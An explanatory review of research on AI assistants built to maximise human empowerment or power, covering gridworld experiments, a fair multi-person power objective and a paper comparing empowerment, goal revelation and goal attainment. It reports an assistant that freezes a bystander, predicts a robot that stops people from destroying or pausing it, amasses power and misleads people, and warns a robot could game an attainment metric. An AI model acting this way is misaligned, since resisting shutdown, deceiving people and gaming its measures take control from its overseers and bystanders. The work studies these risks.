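An assistant that empowers its user may still take control from everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a series of goals. The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and added it up over an episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

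They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
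| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that raised the bystander's control as often as it lowered it would score about 50%. Most of the rates are therefore weak evidence that assistants tend to disempower bystanders, but the 96% is much stronger. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

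The layouts with the largest losses show how disempowerment happens. In one, an assistant maximising the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way because freeing the bystander wouldn't have increased the user's empowerment.

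Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant needs to know what every bystander can do.

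### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure of whether people could get what they might want. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that a person would reach g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which rewards reliability. A person who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power, the same as with empowerment. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the person has 1 bit.

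The robot maximises −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is a person's power in bits and the sum runs over people. A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. If four people have 1 bit each and ξ = 2, no gain to three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to zero.

Because C(g) depends on how people actually behave, the robot takes their mistakes into account. Maximising channel capacity would favour the longest possible menu, but this robot would shorten the menu if people chose badly from long ones. If a person gave the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount were 0.99 per step, the robot would ask for confirmation once before doing something irreversible.

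The objective doesn't include the robot's own power, but the robot may still stop people from switching it off. In a simple model with one person, Heitzig and Potham show that the robot would usually let the person pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. If the person relied on it heavily or was likely to pause it often, it might prevent pausing too. They also expect that the robot could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it understands, and that it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. They base these predictions on small models and informal arguments, and haven't yet tested them with real people.

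### Where the two measures part

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026) connects the two measures through a third. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, so it measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted. The paper proves that

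floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

If people reliably reach their goals, an observer can infer those goals from what happens. The goals can affect what happens only through people's actions, so the actions must influence the outcome at least as much as the goals do. For example, if a person has two equally likely goals and reaches whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, their empowerment is at least 0.53 bits.

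The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot can enable one of two control panels. One panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other panel can take the person to any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps or not at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would enable the useless switches and block all four goals.

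Goal revelation would favour the right panel here, but it can fail too. Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise shows an error. If the person is equally likely to want either drink, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, goal revelation and the person's empowerment are both still 0.9 bits, because each drink still identifies the button. But a person who keeps trusting the labels now never gets the drink they want, and only the attainment measure changes.

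The measures also disagree in worlds not designed to separate them. The paper's simulations used 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states, five goals and eight actions. The same state scored best on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of the worlds, and on both goal revelation and the attainment floor in 42%. These worlds favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were wrong.

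To measure attainment, someone has to list the possible goals and model how people pursue them. The paper warns that a robot which maximises attainment could game the choice of goals. It suggests that designers instead use a deployed system's logs to monitor how often people reach the goals they pursue, compared with how often they would by chance. It advises against training the system on that figure, because doing so would corrupt the measurement.
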